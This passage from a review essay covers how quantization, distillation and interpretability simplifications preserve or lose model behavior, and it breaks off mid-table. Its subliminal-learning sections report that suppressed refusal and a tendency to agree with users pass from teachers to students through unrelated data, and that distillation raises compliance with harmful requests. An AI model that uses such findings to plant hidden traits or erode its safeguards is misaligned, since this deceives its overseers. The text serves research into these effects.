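Kaya found no significant net shift with Q4_K_M, and Kadadekar found that it never changed the refusal rate by more than 2.73 points when a language model judged the replies. But they disagree about Llama-3.2-3B quantized with AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar found that the refusal rate fell by 23 points with AWQ and 21 with GPTQ. Kaya found no significant change with AWQ, and found that the model fulfilled fewer jailbreaks with GPTQ, by 5.2 points, which is a shift in the opposite direction.

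The two studies used different prompts, judges and software, and probably different weights. Because AWQ and GPTQ depend on calibration data, two files with the same label can contain different rounding errors. Kadadekar also used different software for AWQ and GPTQ than for the other formats, which may explain part of the difference in results between formats.

The two researchers could settle much of this by exchanging model files. They could convert all their quantized weights back to 16-bit numbers, as in Kaya's check, and run them in the same program on both sets of prompts, with an 8-bit version as a baseline. If Kadadekar's versions still refused far less than their originals, rounding error would be the cause. If their refusals recovered, the likely cause would be the software or the way it formatted the prompts. If both researchers' versions behaved alike on each set of prompts but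 differently between the sets, the choice of prompts would explain the disagreement.

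## Whether a distilled student copies its teacher or only its scores

Unlike a quantized model, a distilled student usually doesn't inherit the original model's weights. It could match the teacher's test accuracy by learning the task well, without reproducing the teacher's mistakes or its behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

### What the loss constrains

A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer and then turns the scores into probabilities. Distillation first divides the scores z by a temperature τ:

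p_j(x) = exp(z_j(x)/τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k(x)/τ).

At τ = 1, scores of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At τ = 4 they become 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%, so the student gets a stronger signal about how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. The distillation loss is the divergence between the teacher's probabilities p^T and the student's p^S, averaged over the n distillation inputs:

L = (τ²/n) Σ_i Σ_j p_j^T(x_i) log[p_j^T(x_i) / p_j^S(x_i)].

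The distillation loss compares the teacher's and student's probabilities only on the n inputs used for distillation, and it is zero only when they match on all of them. Suppose a teacher computes x and its student computes x + x(x − 1)(x − 2). They match at 0, 1 and 2, but at 3 the teacher gives 3 and the student gives 9. Real networks seldom diverge this much, but the loss doesn't prevent it. Any match on other inputs has to come from something else the two networks share, such as their architecture or starting weights.

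### Students that could have matched their teachers

In 2021, Stanton and colleagues tested students with the same architecture as their teachers, so a perfect copy was always possible. For an easy task, they trained a small teacher on only 200 handwritten digits, which left it about 85% accurate, then distilled it using up to about 760,000 images of handwritten characters. The student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images, so it must have copied most of the teacher's mistakes too.

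On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement between a ResNet-56 and its student stayed below 80%. With little extra data, the student outscored its teacher, which an exact copy could not do. Adding artificial images to the distillation set raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. When the teacher was a more accurate group of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together.

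Stanton and colleagues first looked for the cause in the distillation data. When they distilled five networks into one student, the best way of altering the images gave 86% agreement between the student and its teacher, only slightly more than the 84.5% from ordinary crops and flips. They then measured agreement on the distillation images themselves, where the loss does constrain the student. It was 95% when they added 50,000 artificial images, but only 60% when they combined heavy rotations, flips and color changes. Since the students failed to match their teachers even on the images used to train them, Stanton and colleagues blamed the optimization.

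Longer training helped only a little. A ResNet-20 student reached 78.95% agreement on its training images after 300 epochs and 83.3% after 5,000. Starting weights mattered much more. Stanton and colleagues started students at

θ_S = λθ_T + (1 − λ)θ_R,

a blend of the teacher's final weights θ_T and random weights θ_R. With λ at 0.25 or below, the students settled on a different solution. At 0.375 and above, agreement rose to nearly 100%. Starting from the weights the teacher had *before* training made no difference, with test agreement of 77.1% against 77.2% from a random start.

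Some of the agreement between students and their teacher did not come from copying. Students distilled from an unrelated teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. All these tests used ordinary images, so they don't show how much students and teacher would agree under a distribution shift.

### Answers, reasoning and uncertainty in language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found a similar gap in language models. They distilled students with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights using three methods and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation raised math scores by 10.4% for the smallest Qwen student and 0.2% for the largest. Students that performed better did not agree with their teachers more often. Across six math tests, the correlation between performance and agreement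 ranged from −0.09 to −0.63. Performance was also unrelated to how closely the wording of a student's reasoning matched the teacher's.

These correlations are hard to interpret because they pool students of different sizes and because "performance" seems to mean the gain from distillation, at least in a related analysis where it falls as students get larger. They also don't show that the teacher was irrelevant. Adding heavy random noise to the teacher's scores cut one student's math accuracy from 55.87% to 5.85%.

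A student can also reproduce a teacher's typical answer but not its uncertainty. If a teacher gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, a student trained on a single sample may learn only one of them. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) distilled GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, into ten smaller students using biomedical questions. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's. Training on five sampled answers per question instead of one raised the match between the teacher's and students' variability (R²) from 0.071 to 0.138, and a weighted version reached 0.152.

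That improvement is less impressive given that a model fine-tuned without distillation scored 0.151. In another of Cui and Pei's experiments, which held the training answers and starting weights fixed, students varied slightly more than the teacher. Learning from single samples therefore risks narrowing a student's answers, but distillation does not consistently have that effect.

### Shifted test sets

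*Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test of distilled language models under distribution shift. It compares BERT with two distilled versions, DistilBERT and MiniLM, and with two models of the same reduced size made without distillation, one that keeps BERT's first six layers and a six-layer model pretrained from scratch.

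The table covers two tasks. The first is deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its shifted test, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs on which shortcuts such as counting shared words fail. The second is checking claims against evidence, with a shifted test that removes cues in the claims that give away the answer. Figures are percent accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Inference, ordinary | Inference, HANS | Fact checking, ordinary | Fact checking, shifted |
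|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 |
| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 |
| First six layers of BERT | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 52.6 |
| Six layers, pretrained from scratch | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 |

DistilBERT lost 1.9 points on ordinary inference pairs and 8.6 points on HANS, where it did little better than guessing. Pruning gave an even clearer example. BERT with 20% of its weights removed scored 84.4% on ordinary pairs, slightly higher than the original, but 4.3 points lower than the original on HANS. On a third task, recognizing duplicate questions, DistilBERT lost about a point or less on every test.

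Du and colleagues partly blame distillation itself, because their measure of extra loss under shift averaged 1.16 for the distilled models and 1.13 to 1.16 for the undistilled ones. That difference is tiny, and the undistilled models lost almost as much on HANS, so most of the damage probably comes from being small, as it may have in Shen and colleagues' image networks. The experiment also provides little evidence about fidelity, because DistilBERT and MiniLM copied BERT on general text and then learned each task from its labels. They were not trained to match the answers of a BERT already trained on the task.

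Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, did distill on the tasks. They trained teachers with methods meant to discourage shortcuts, then checked whether the students inherited the benefit. Students generally agreed with their teachers on ordinary inputs but often diverged widely on shifted ones. Some of this divergence would be expected anyway, because less accurate models have more room to disagree. Very small students of much larger teachers showed the reverse, agreeing with their teachers more on shifted inputs than on ordinary ones. On shifted text tests, students trained without a teacher came within about a point of the distilled ones, so the teachers' robustness had not carried over to any useful degree.

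Distillation can still improve robustness. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) used it during pretraining and improved perplexity by up to 8.9% on text unlike the training data, compared with 4.3% on similar text. These gains are not evidence that the student copies its teacher.

### Distilled reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, is useful to study because its developer also released six students distilled from it. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the teacher went through a stage of safety training with a reward model trained on 106,000 labeled prompts. The students were trained on about 800,000 of the teacher's outputs and had no documented safety training of their own. Any caution they learned from the teacher had to come from those outputs.

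*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested whether models could identify risky content. The six students averaged 74.00%, compared with 76.17% for the models they were built from. The students and their teacher together averaged 73.63%, which implies that the teacher scored about 71.4% if all seven models count equally. In that case, the students' average would have moved a little less than halfway from the original models' average to the teacher's score.

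Most other safety tests compare students with their own starting models rather than their teachers. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models gave stereotyped answers to harmless prompts in 10.50% of cases, compared with 4.91% for ordinary chat models. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that training on reasoning examples weakened the existing safety behavior of Qwen models. Such losses could come from the teacher or from the extra training.

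Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, give a reason to suspect that the training itself makes students less safe. They distilled three students on harmless instructions. On one safety test, a Gemma student's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 16.04% to 51.36% after distillation in the model's usual chat format. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with no teacher, raised it to 53.18%. Distillation did more harm than fine-tuning on some other tests, including one on which the Llama student's rate rose to 39.75%, compared with 22.50% after fine-tuning. The largest losses of safety appeared only when teacher and student both used the chat format.

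Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared the DeepSeek students with their teacher directly. The best student averaged 96.4% on a set of reasoning tasks, close to the teacher's 97.2%, though the model it was built from already scored 95.3%. They then measured which problems each model reasoned about at greatest length. The students' pattern correlated with the teacher's at only 0.32, slightly below the 0.39 of the undistilled models. The students wrote more overall but did not save their effort for the same problems as the teacher. (The undistilled models' figure counts their whole answer and the students' only the reasoning, so the small difference between 0.32 and 0.39 means little.)

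*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) offers the best evidence that students copy something their scores don't show. It distilled small Qwen models from three teachers with similar benchmark scores. One teacher was much worse than the others at recovering after its reasoning had gone off track, and its students also recovered less well than the other students, despite similar benchmark scores. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) found that a Qwen student inherited an over-specialized teacher's strength in its specialty and its weakness elsewhere, even though the teacher came from a different model family.

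### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some students acquire traits that their training data doesn't mention. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name cats when asked for its favorite animal.

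Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by considering a single small training step. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight on a given input. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first step is proportional to

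E[JᵀJ]Δ,

where E is the average over the distillation inputs. The overlap between this step and the teacher's is

Δᵀ E[JᵀJ] Δ = E[‖JΔ‖²] ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so for any inputs, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. If the teacher took a gradient step that reduced some loss, the student's step will also reduce that loss slightly or leave it unchanged.

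A student can move toward its teacher's weights without moving toward the teacher's answer on every input. Suppose both models output ax + b, with a and b starting at 0, and training raises the teacher's a to 0.1. The student trains only on x = 2, where the teacher outputs 0.2. One gradient step of size 0.1 moves the student to a = 0.04 and b = 0.02. At x = 5, which the student was not trained on, its output rises from 0 to 0.22, toward the teacher's 0.5. But at x = −0.3, the student's output rises to 0.008, away from the teacher's −0.03.

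### Where the one-step argument stops

The guarantee covers one small step from shared starting weights. After that, the student's gradients are computed at new weights, where the overlap could be negative. If the networks start from different weights, the gap between their outputs also includes their initial differences. The overlap can also be zero, so the argument doesn't predict how much of a trait the student will pick up.

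Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They gave a digit classifier three extra outputs that stood for no digit and trained the teacher only on the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55.28% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

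In 78% of its steps, the student moved partly in the direction that improves digit recognition, though the overlap was very weak (the average cosine was 0.0075). When Kitkana and Arora removed that overlap from each step, accuracy fell to 10.14%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. So the one-step mechanism can persist over many steps, although results ranged from 26% to 76% across runs.

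This seems to contradict Stanton and colleagues, who found no benefit from sharing the teacher's initial weights. But their students learned the task directly from the teacher's full outputs on real photographs, which probably outweighed any small effect of the shared initial weights. Their teachers had also trained for much longer. In the language-model experiments, the teacher is usually the student's own starting model with an instruction or a small modification, so the student begins very near the teacher's final state. That is closer to Stanton and colleagues' successful blends than to their shared random start.

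Even there, the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation). One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of replies before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of replies when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in 12.9% without it. Their title is too strong as a general claim, since the digit classifiers show the effect without LoRA.

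The transferred trait can be more serious than a favorite animal. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusal inside a teacher and fine-tuned students on its answers to 1,000 harmless prompts. At the strongest setting, a Qwen teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%. After adjusting for a control student, the student had picked up 61% of the teacher's increase in compliance. A Llama student picked up almost none of the increase until its teacher was badly compromised, and then it picked up 25–32%. Teacher and student shared a base model, and the test had only 100 prompts.

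A student doesn't always need the teacher's starting weights to pick up its preferences. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) removed a favored name from the distillation loss and found that the student's probability of producing it still rose to 0.40 on average. The preference passed through related words, whose scores are tied to the name's score by the language model's output layer. This also happened when the student and teacher started from different weights. A tendency to agree with the user also passed to students, at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, but mainly through the rest of the network.

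### When to expect copying, and how to test for it

Copying beyond the training inputs is most likely when the student starts close to the teacher's final weights. Cheng and colleagues propose such a start as one remedy for lost robustness. It should also help to train on the teacher's full probabilities, or several sampled answers, and to cover the kinds of input that matter later. More data can help even when it looks irrelevant: in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a measure of a hidden trait rose from 2.0 with 10,000 examples to 8.5 with 60,000. A small student that starts from random weights and sees one answer per question is the least likely to be a faithful copy. (Distilling a model after unlearning relies on this sort of incomplete copying to leave the unwanted knowledge behind.)

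A good test needs at least two teachers with similar test scores but different behavior off distribution. Each would train a student from the same starting weights on the same inputs, and the researchers would compare all four models on shifted inputs kept out of distillation. Suppose teacher A gets 300 of 1,000 shifted questions wrong and its student repeats 180 of those wrong answers, or 60%. If teacher B's student gives 150 of A's 300 wrong answers, or 50%, only about 10 percentage points can be credited to copying A. If B's student gives only 60 of them, or 20%, the figure is 40 points.

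Repeating the test with students that start from random weights, from a shared base model and from near the teacher's final weights would show how much of the copying depends on the starting weights. A student trained without a teacher would show which errors come from the task or from the student's small size. The result would still hold only for the kinds of input tested, a limit that *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) includes in its definition of a successful copy. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* comes close to this design with its three teachers, but it compares how often models recover, not whether a student fails on the same problems as its teacher.

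## Simplified models as explanations, tested on new kinds of input

A simplified model meant to explain a network has to match the network's outputs, including the wrong ones, on inputs that nobody has tried yet. This requirement doesn't apply to a distilled student, which can be useful even if it solves the task differently.

### Why a few dimensions might explain a network

A network's internal vectors can have thousands of dimensions, too many to inspect. But if four dimensions, or 16 clusters, are enough to reproduce its predictions, they plausibly carry the information the network uses. A researcher can plot the four dimensions and look for a rule that explains the predictions. If the network follows that rule, the rule should also predict its answers on new inputs.

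Researchers began to extract simple state machines from trained recurrent networks in the early 1990s, before transformers existed, according to *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020). Most assumed that the hidden states of a well-trained network fall into clusters, and that each cluster corresponds to one state of a machine with a fixed table of rules. The rules apply to strings of any length, so the machine makes predictions far beyond the training data.

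Simplification has sometimes worked very well. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) studies a one-layer transformer that does modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network represents numbers as sines and cosines at a few key frequencies. Removing those frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it. This is good evidence that the network's algorithm relies on those few frequencies. It is weaker evidence about behavior on unfamiliar inputs, because modular addition has a finite set of possible inputs, all of the same form.

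### Matching brackets

Friedman and colleagues tested the prediction directly with their bracket-matching networks. After the string ( [ ] { }, for example, only the first bracket is still open, so the next closing bracket must be round. They used 20 types of bracket and scored the networks only on closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opening brackets.

A transformer can solve this task in two layers. The first computes the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In the example, the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. The current depth is 1, so that is the round bracket at the start.

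The trained networks had two layers with one attention head each (a head is a unit that determines which earlier positions to draw on). Friedman and colleagues plotted the second head's queries and keys along their main directions and found the vectors arranged by depth, much as this algorithm requires. From this plot alone, a researcher could reasonably conclude that the network matches brackets by depth.

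They went on to build the simplified models that such plots imply. The head scores an earlier position by multiplying its key k by the current query q:

q · k = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + q₃₂k₃₂.

*Singular value decomposition* rotates the axes so that the first captures as much of the vectors' total squared length as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Projecting onto the top four directions keeps only the first four products in the sum. Clustering limits the head to a fixed table of cases. One-hot attention (the one-word rule) doesn't change the scores but gives all the weight to the highest-scoring word.

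The table compares the simplified models with the originals on three kinds of test string. A string's structure is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, whatever their types.

| Test strings | Original's accuracy | Few dimensions or clusters | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures, new bracket types | Perfect | Close match | Close match |
| New structures | Nearly perfect | Worse than the original | Close match |
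| Greater depth | About 75% | Worse than the original | Slightly better than the original |

With only four dimensions, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar structures. The two agreed much less often on new structures, although the original still got nearly all of them right. Anyone who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalized.

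The familiar-structure set is unusually easy, which makes this result less surprising. Its longest string has 30 tokens, while training strings could have up to 512. Friedman and colleagues also drew fresh strings in the same way as the training data, and almost all of these had new structures. (Strings of 32 brackets alone have more than 30 million possible structures.) The results on these strings were nearly identical to those on long strings with new structures. So an ordinary held-out test would have revealed the four-dimension version's failure on new structures, which is not really a failure off distribution.

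The deeper strings are a real distribution shift because they exceed the depths seen in training. On these strings, a simplified version with eight dimensions had much the same overall pattern of errors as the original network, but it did poorly at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training limit, where the original succeeded. The simplified version explained some of the original's errors at depths seen in training, but not those at greater depths. A second network, trained from different random weights, behaved similarly.

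### When the simplified model does better

One-hot attention erred in the other direction, slightly outperforming the original on deeper strings, so a researcher who studied it would have expected the original to do better than it did. Its advantage was largest at greater depths and where the original already gave the right bracket the most weight. In those cases the original still gave too much weight to other brackets.

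Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, suggest a likely reason. Transformers turn attention scores into weights with softmax, the same formula that classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities. If the scores of n items never differ by more than δ, no item can receive a weight above

e^δ / n.

As n grows, every attention weight must therefore shrink toward zero. Suppose the right bracket scores 5 points more than every other position. It gets 88% of the weight when there are 20 other positions, but 43% when there are 200. One-hot attention gives it 100% in both cases.

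Friedman and colleagues did not test this explanation. In their plots, the vectors for unfamiliar depths were less well separated, which would bring the scores closer together and may also have contributed. Veličković and colleagues warn that one-hot attention can reduce a trained network's accuracy when the wrong item has the highest score, so it isn't a general remedy.

One-hot attention needs no calibration data, so a poor choice of data can't explain its mismatch with the original model. It matched the original on every kind of string except the deeper ones, so matching under one shift did not guarantee matching under another.

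### Small directions that decide the answer

Friedman and colleagues traced the other simplified models' errors to a coarse feature, whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. This feature was prominent in the main directions of the queries and keys. On new structures, the simplified models tended to choose a position an even number of places away from the right one. They still distinguished odd from even depths but had lost some of the finer information that separates, say, depth 5 from depth 7. The coarse feature might be enough for easy strings with few candidate positions.

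A small example shows how a reduction can lose the information that matters. Suppose a network's internal state has two coordinates, a and b, and the network answers "yes" when a + 5b is positive. On ordinary inputs, a is +10 or −10 and b is +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. The variance of a is 100 and the variance of b is 1, so b accounts for about 1% of the total. A reduction to one dimension keeps a and drops b. On these inputs, dropping b never changes the answer, because 5b shifts the sum by only 5 and a is always 10 away from zero.

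On new inputs where a is only +2 or −2, the sum always has the same sign as b, so the direction with 1% of the original variance determines every answer. The reduced model still uses the sign of a, which matches the sign of b half the time, so its agreement with the original model falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance level.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found something similar in trained networks. They trained a small network with 32 binary inputs to report two features. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly. When they kept only the top two principal components (the directions of greatest variance), it still reported the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the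 hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four components.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that used an easy feature and a hard one in the same way, to produce one answer each. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last internal layer, and the hard one for about 5%. Part of this gap comes from the order of learning, since networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first account for more of the variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap.

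Lampinen and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for Friedman's results. If harder inputs depend on features that are harder to learn, a variance-based reduction will tend to lose those features. However, harder features are not always represented more weakly. In one of their experiments, image networks with residual connections (links that let signals skip layers) represented shape more strongly than color, although shape was harder to learn.

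### Variance and importance in language models

In larger networks, too, variance can be a poor guide to what a direction does. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) expresses the problem as a product:

importance = variance × sensitivity,

where sensitivity is how strongly the output responds to a direction. A reduction by principal components takes account only of the variance. Eight of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held about 95% of the variance in its middle layers, but keeping only those eight raised its perplexity to 3,441. Even 256 dimensions, with about 99.9% of the variance, left it at 145.

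Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found an even larger gap between a direction's variance and its effect on the output in GPT-2's final layer, where two directions held 90% of the variance. Removing the variation along those two barely hurt performance, but keeping only the 32 highest-variance directions raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. Quemy also pushed the internal state a fixed distance in various directions and measured how far the predictions moved. They moved by 0.12 nats on average for the highest-variance directions, 0.56 for random directions, and 6.0 for directions chosen for their effect on the output.

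The directions with the most variance are sometimes also the ones that matter most for the output, as was roughly the case in the final layers of a small Pythia model and a Qwen model. But all six models that Quemy tested, with up to 7 billion weights, needed 70–90% of their final layer's dimensions to stay within 5% of their normal perplexity. A few dimensions can describe what one attention head does on one task, but they are very unlikely to replace everything a layer passes on.

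Rare tokens accounted for much of this demand. A typical common token needed only eight dimensions, while a typical rare token needed more than 128. An average over ordinary text therefore understates the damage to performance on unusual text. Hooker and colleagues made a similar argument about pruned image classifiers.

### Predicting computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated their test on a more practical task, predicting the next character in a computer program. They trained transformers with four layers and four heads per layer on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. They then projected the queries and keys of one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. They included only characters that the original model had predicted correctly, so that lower accuracy on unfamiliar code could not by itself increase the disagreement.

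Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, three languages the networks had not seen. There was no discernible gap on Java functions with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, other nearby clues help to predict the next bracket, so losing some precision in one head matters less. The gap grew somewhat when they assigned the bracket types at random and added more of them, which supports this explanation.

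The gaps were larger for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. In the worst case, which involved repeated words, reducing one attention head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unseen language. This head seems to be part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. But the simplified head already matched the original poorly on Java, so a check on Java would have given some warning.

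The simplified and original models also agreed less overall when the original's prediction was wrong. The main comparison excludes these cases, which matter most to someone who wants to predict the original's failures.

In a third task, the networks translated simple instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. There was a small but consistent gap on sequences longer than those in training, but none on new combinations of the verb "jump". Earlier work had found that networks which generalize well on this task represent "jump" much like other verbs. If these networks do too, the calibration data already covered the region of internal space that the new "jump" inputs occupied.

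### Larger models and whole mechanisms

All these networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole mechanism at once might cause larger gaps, but they did not test this.

Single components can also be hard to interpret. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) examines transformers trained on the same family of bracket languages. Many different attention patterns can solve the task, so the transformers' attention typically did not match the tidy pattern a person would design. A head that looks like part of a familiar algorithm may therefore be part of a different one.

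Some evidence comes from Chinchilla, a much larger language model with 70 billion weights. Before Friedman's study appeared, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied nearly the same projection to Chinchilla in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. They studied the heads that pick out the letter of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. To test a simplified version, they copied its attention from one question into another and measured how well the model then predicted the first question's answer.

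On questions with the usual labels A to D, three dimensions worked as well as the full queries and keys. Changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when Lieberum and colleagues replaced the labels with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version did significantly worse than the full one and recovered only a third to half of the loss. The three dimensions seem to encode partly "the nth item in a list" and partly the particular letters A to D. Someone who had looked only at ordinary questions could easily have concluded that they encode only position in the list. This is one group of heads in one model, but it suggests that the problem also occurs outside toy networks.

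### Would broader calibration data solve it?

The simplifications may have failed because they came from too narrow a sample, and Friedman and colleagues accept that broader data might close some gaps. For example, clusters computed from strings nested at most 10 deep have no center for depth 15, but adding deeper strings could supply one. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that unlabeled data from the new distribution can restore much of the lost faithfulness in sparse autoencoders, a related kind of simplification.

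Broader calibration data can't help with a shift that nobody anticipated, and it may not be enough even for one that somebody did. In the two-coordinate example, suppose half of the calibration data came from the new inputs. The variance of a would be 52 and that of b still 1, so b would hold about 2% of the total and the reduction would still drop it. Even if all the data came from the new inputs, b would hold only 20% of the variance, and the reduction would drop it again. Testing the reduced model on the new inputs would reveal the problem, but recalculating its main direction would not fix it.

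Taking sensitivity into account helps, but the result still depends on the data. If sensitivity is the square of each coordinate's coefficient, a has an importance of 100 on ordinary inputs and b has 25, so a one-dimensional reduction would again keep a. On the new inputs, a has an importance of 4 and b still has 25, so the reduction would keep b. Quemy found that reductions trained to preserve the model's predictions on encyclopedia text still beat simpler ones on children's stories, but fell further short of the original model on the stories than on the encyclopedia text.

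### Choosing directions by intervention

Researchers can also look for directions by changing them and checking whether the answer changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this with a Llama model of 8 billion weights in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. If part of the internal state encodes whether the price is within the limits, then copying that part from one prompt into another should make the model give the first prompt's answer to the second.

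They then used these parts to predict whether the model would answer a new prompt correctly. For each new prompt, they copied the relevant part of the model's internal state into several familiar prompts and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. If it did, they predicted that the model would answer the new prompt correctly. They tested ten kinds of shift, including typos, rephrased instructions and distracting text, and this method gave the best predictions on eight.

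The method's advantage was greatest where researchers already understood the mechanism well. In one such task, the model had to retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 83% when the names came from another language. The method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 99.7% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the model's own confidence. On general-knowledge questions with distracting text added, where Huang and colleagues knew only part of the mechanism, the method scored 81.0% and the model's confidence 77.0%.

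These results are the best evidence here that an account of a network's internals can help predict its behavior on new kinds of input. But the method predicts only whether an answer is right, not which wrong answer the model will give. It also needs the original model's internal state for every new prompt, so it can check a running model but can't serve as a simpler replacement.

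## Whether circuits and sparse replacement models hold beyond their data

Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time. A circuit covers everything a network does on one task, and a replacement model can cover every layer, so both describe more of the original network. But both are derived from a sample of inputs, which has the same role as calibration data in pruning, and they may fail on inputs unlike that sample.

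### How researchers find a circuit

The search starts with many prompts for one task, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers might pair this prompt with an altered one in which Mary gives the apple, so the right answer is "John". They then score each connection between components by replacing its signal with the one from the altered prompt and measuring how far the lead of "Mary" over "John" falls. An 8-billion-weight model has roughly a million connections, so most methods use gradients to estimate the effect of each swap instead of making every swap. The researchers average each connection's score over all the prompts and keep the top few percent. To test the result, they replace the signals on all the other connections with those from the altered prompts.

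Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the usual formula for faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the altered prompt's answer. G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every signal replaced by its value from the altered prompt. Suppose Mary leads by 4 in G, trails by 4 in ∅, and leads by 2.4 in C. Faithfulness is then 6.4/8, or 0.8, which is a common target. The score exceeds 1 if Mary's lead is larger in the circuit than in the full model, and it can also fall below 0.

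Faithfulness does not measure the share of answers that the circuit keeps. With these numbers, a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.27 would put John ahead by 1.84. If Mary trailed by only 1 with every signal replaced, a circuit with the same faithfulness would put her ahead by 0.35.

An average over prompts is also weak evidence of whether a circuit reproduces the original's mistakes, because those are usually rare. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses 17,416 validation prompts like the one about Mary and John, and GPT-2 gets 177 of them wrong. A circuit that always named the right person would agree with GPT-2 on 99% of the prompts and reproduce none of its mistakes.

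### One task in several versions

Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. Their four tasks were naming a recipient (as above), saying which object is in a given box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. They wrote 32 variants that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter but kept the rule. For each variant, they found a circuit from 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of connections, and tested it on 200 new prompts from each related variant. They did this for GPT-2, a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen model with 7 billion, leaving out tasks that a model did badly.

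A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower on the other variant than that variant's own circuit did, and the gap was larger than sampling different prompts would produce by chance. The table counts pairs of variants.

| Task | Both circuits transferred | Only one transferred | Neither transferred |
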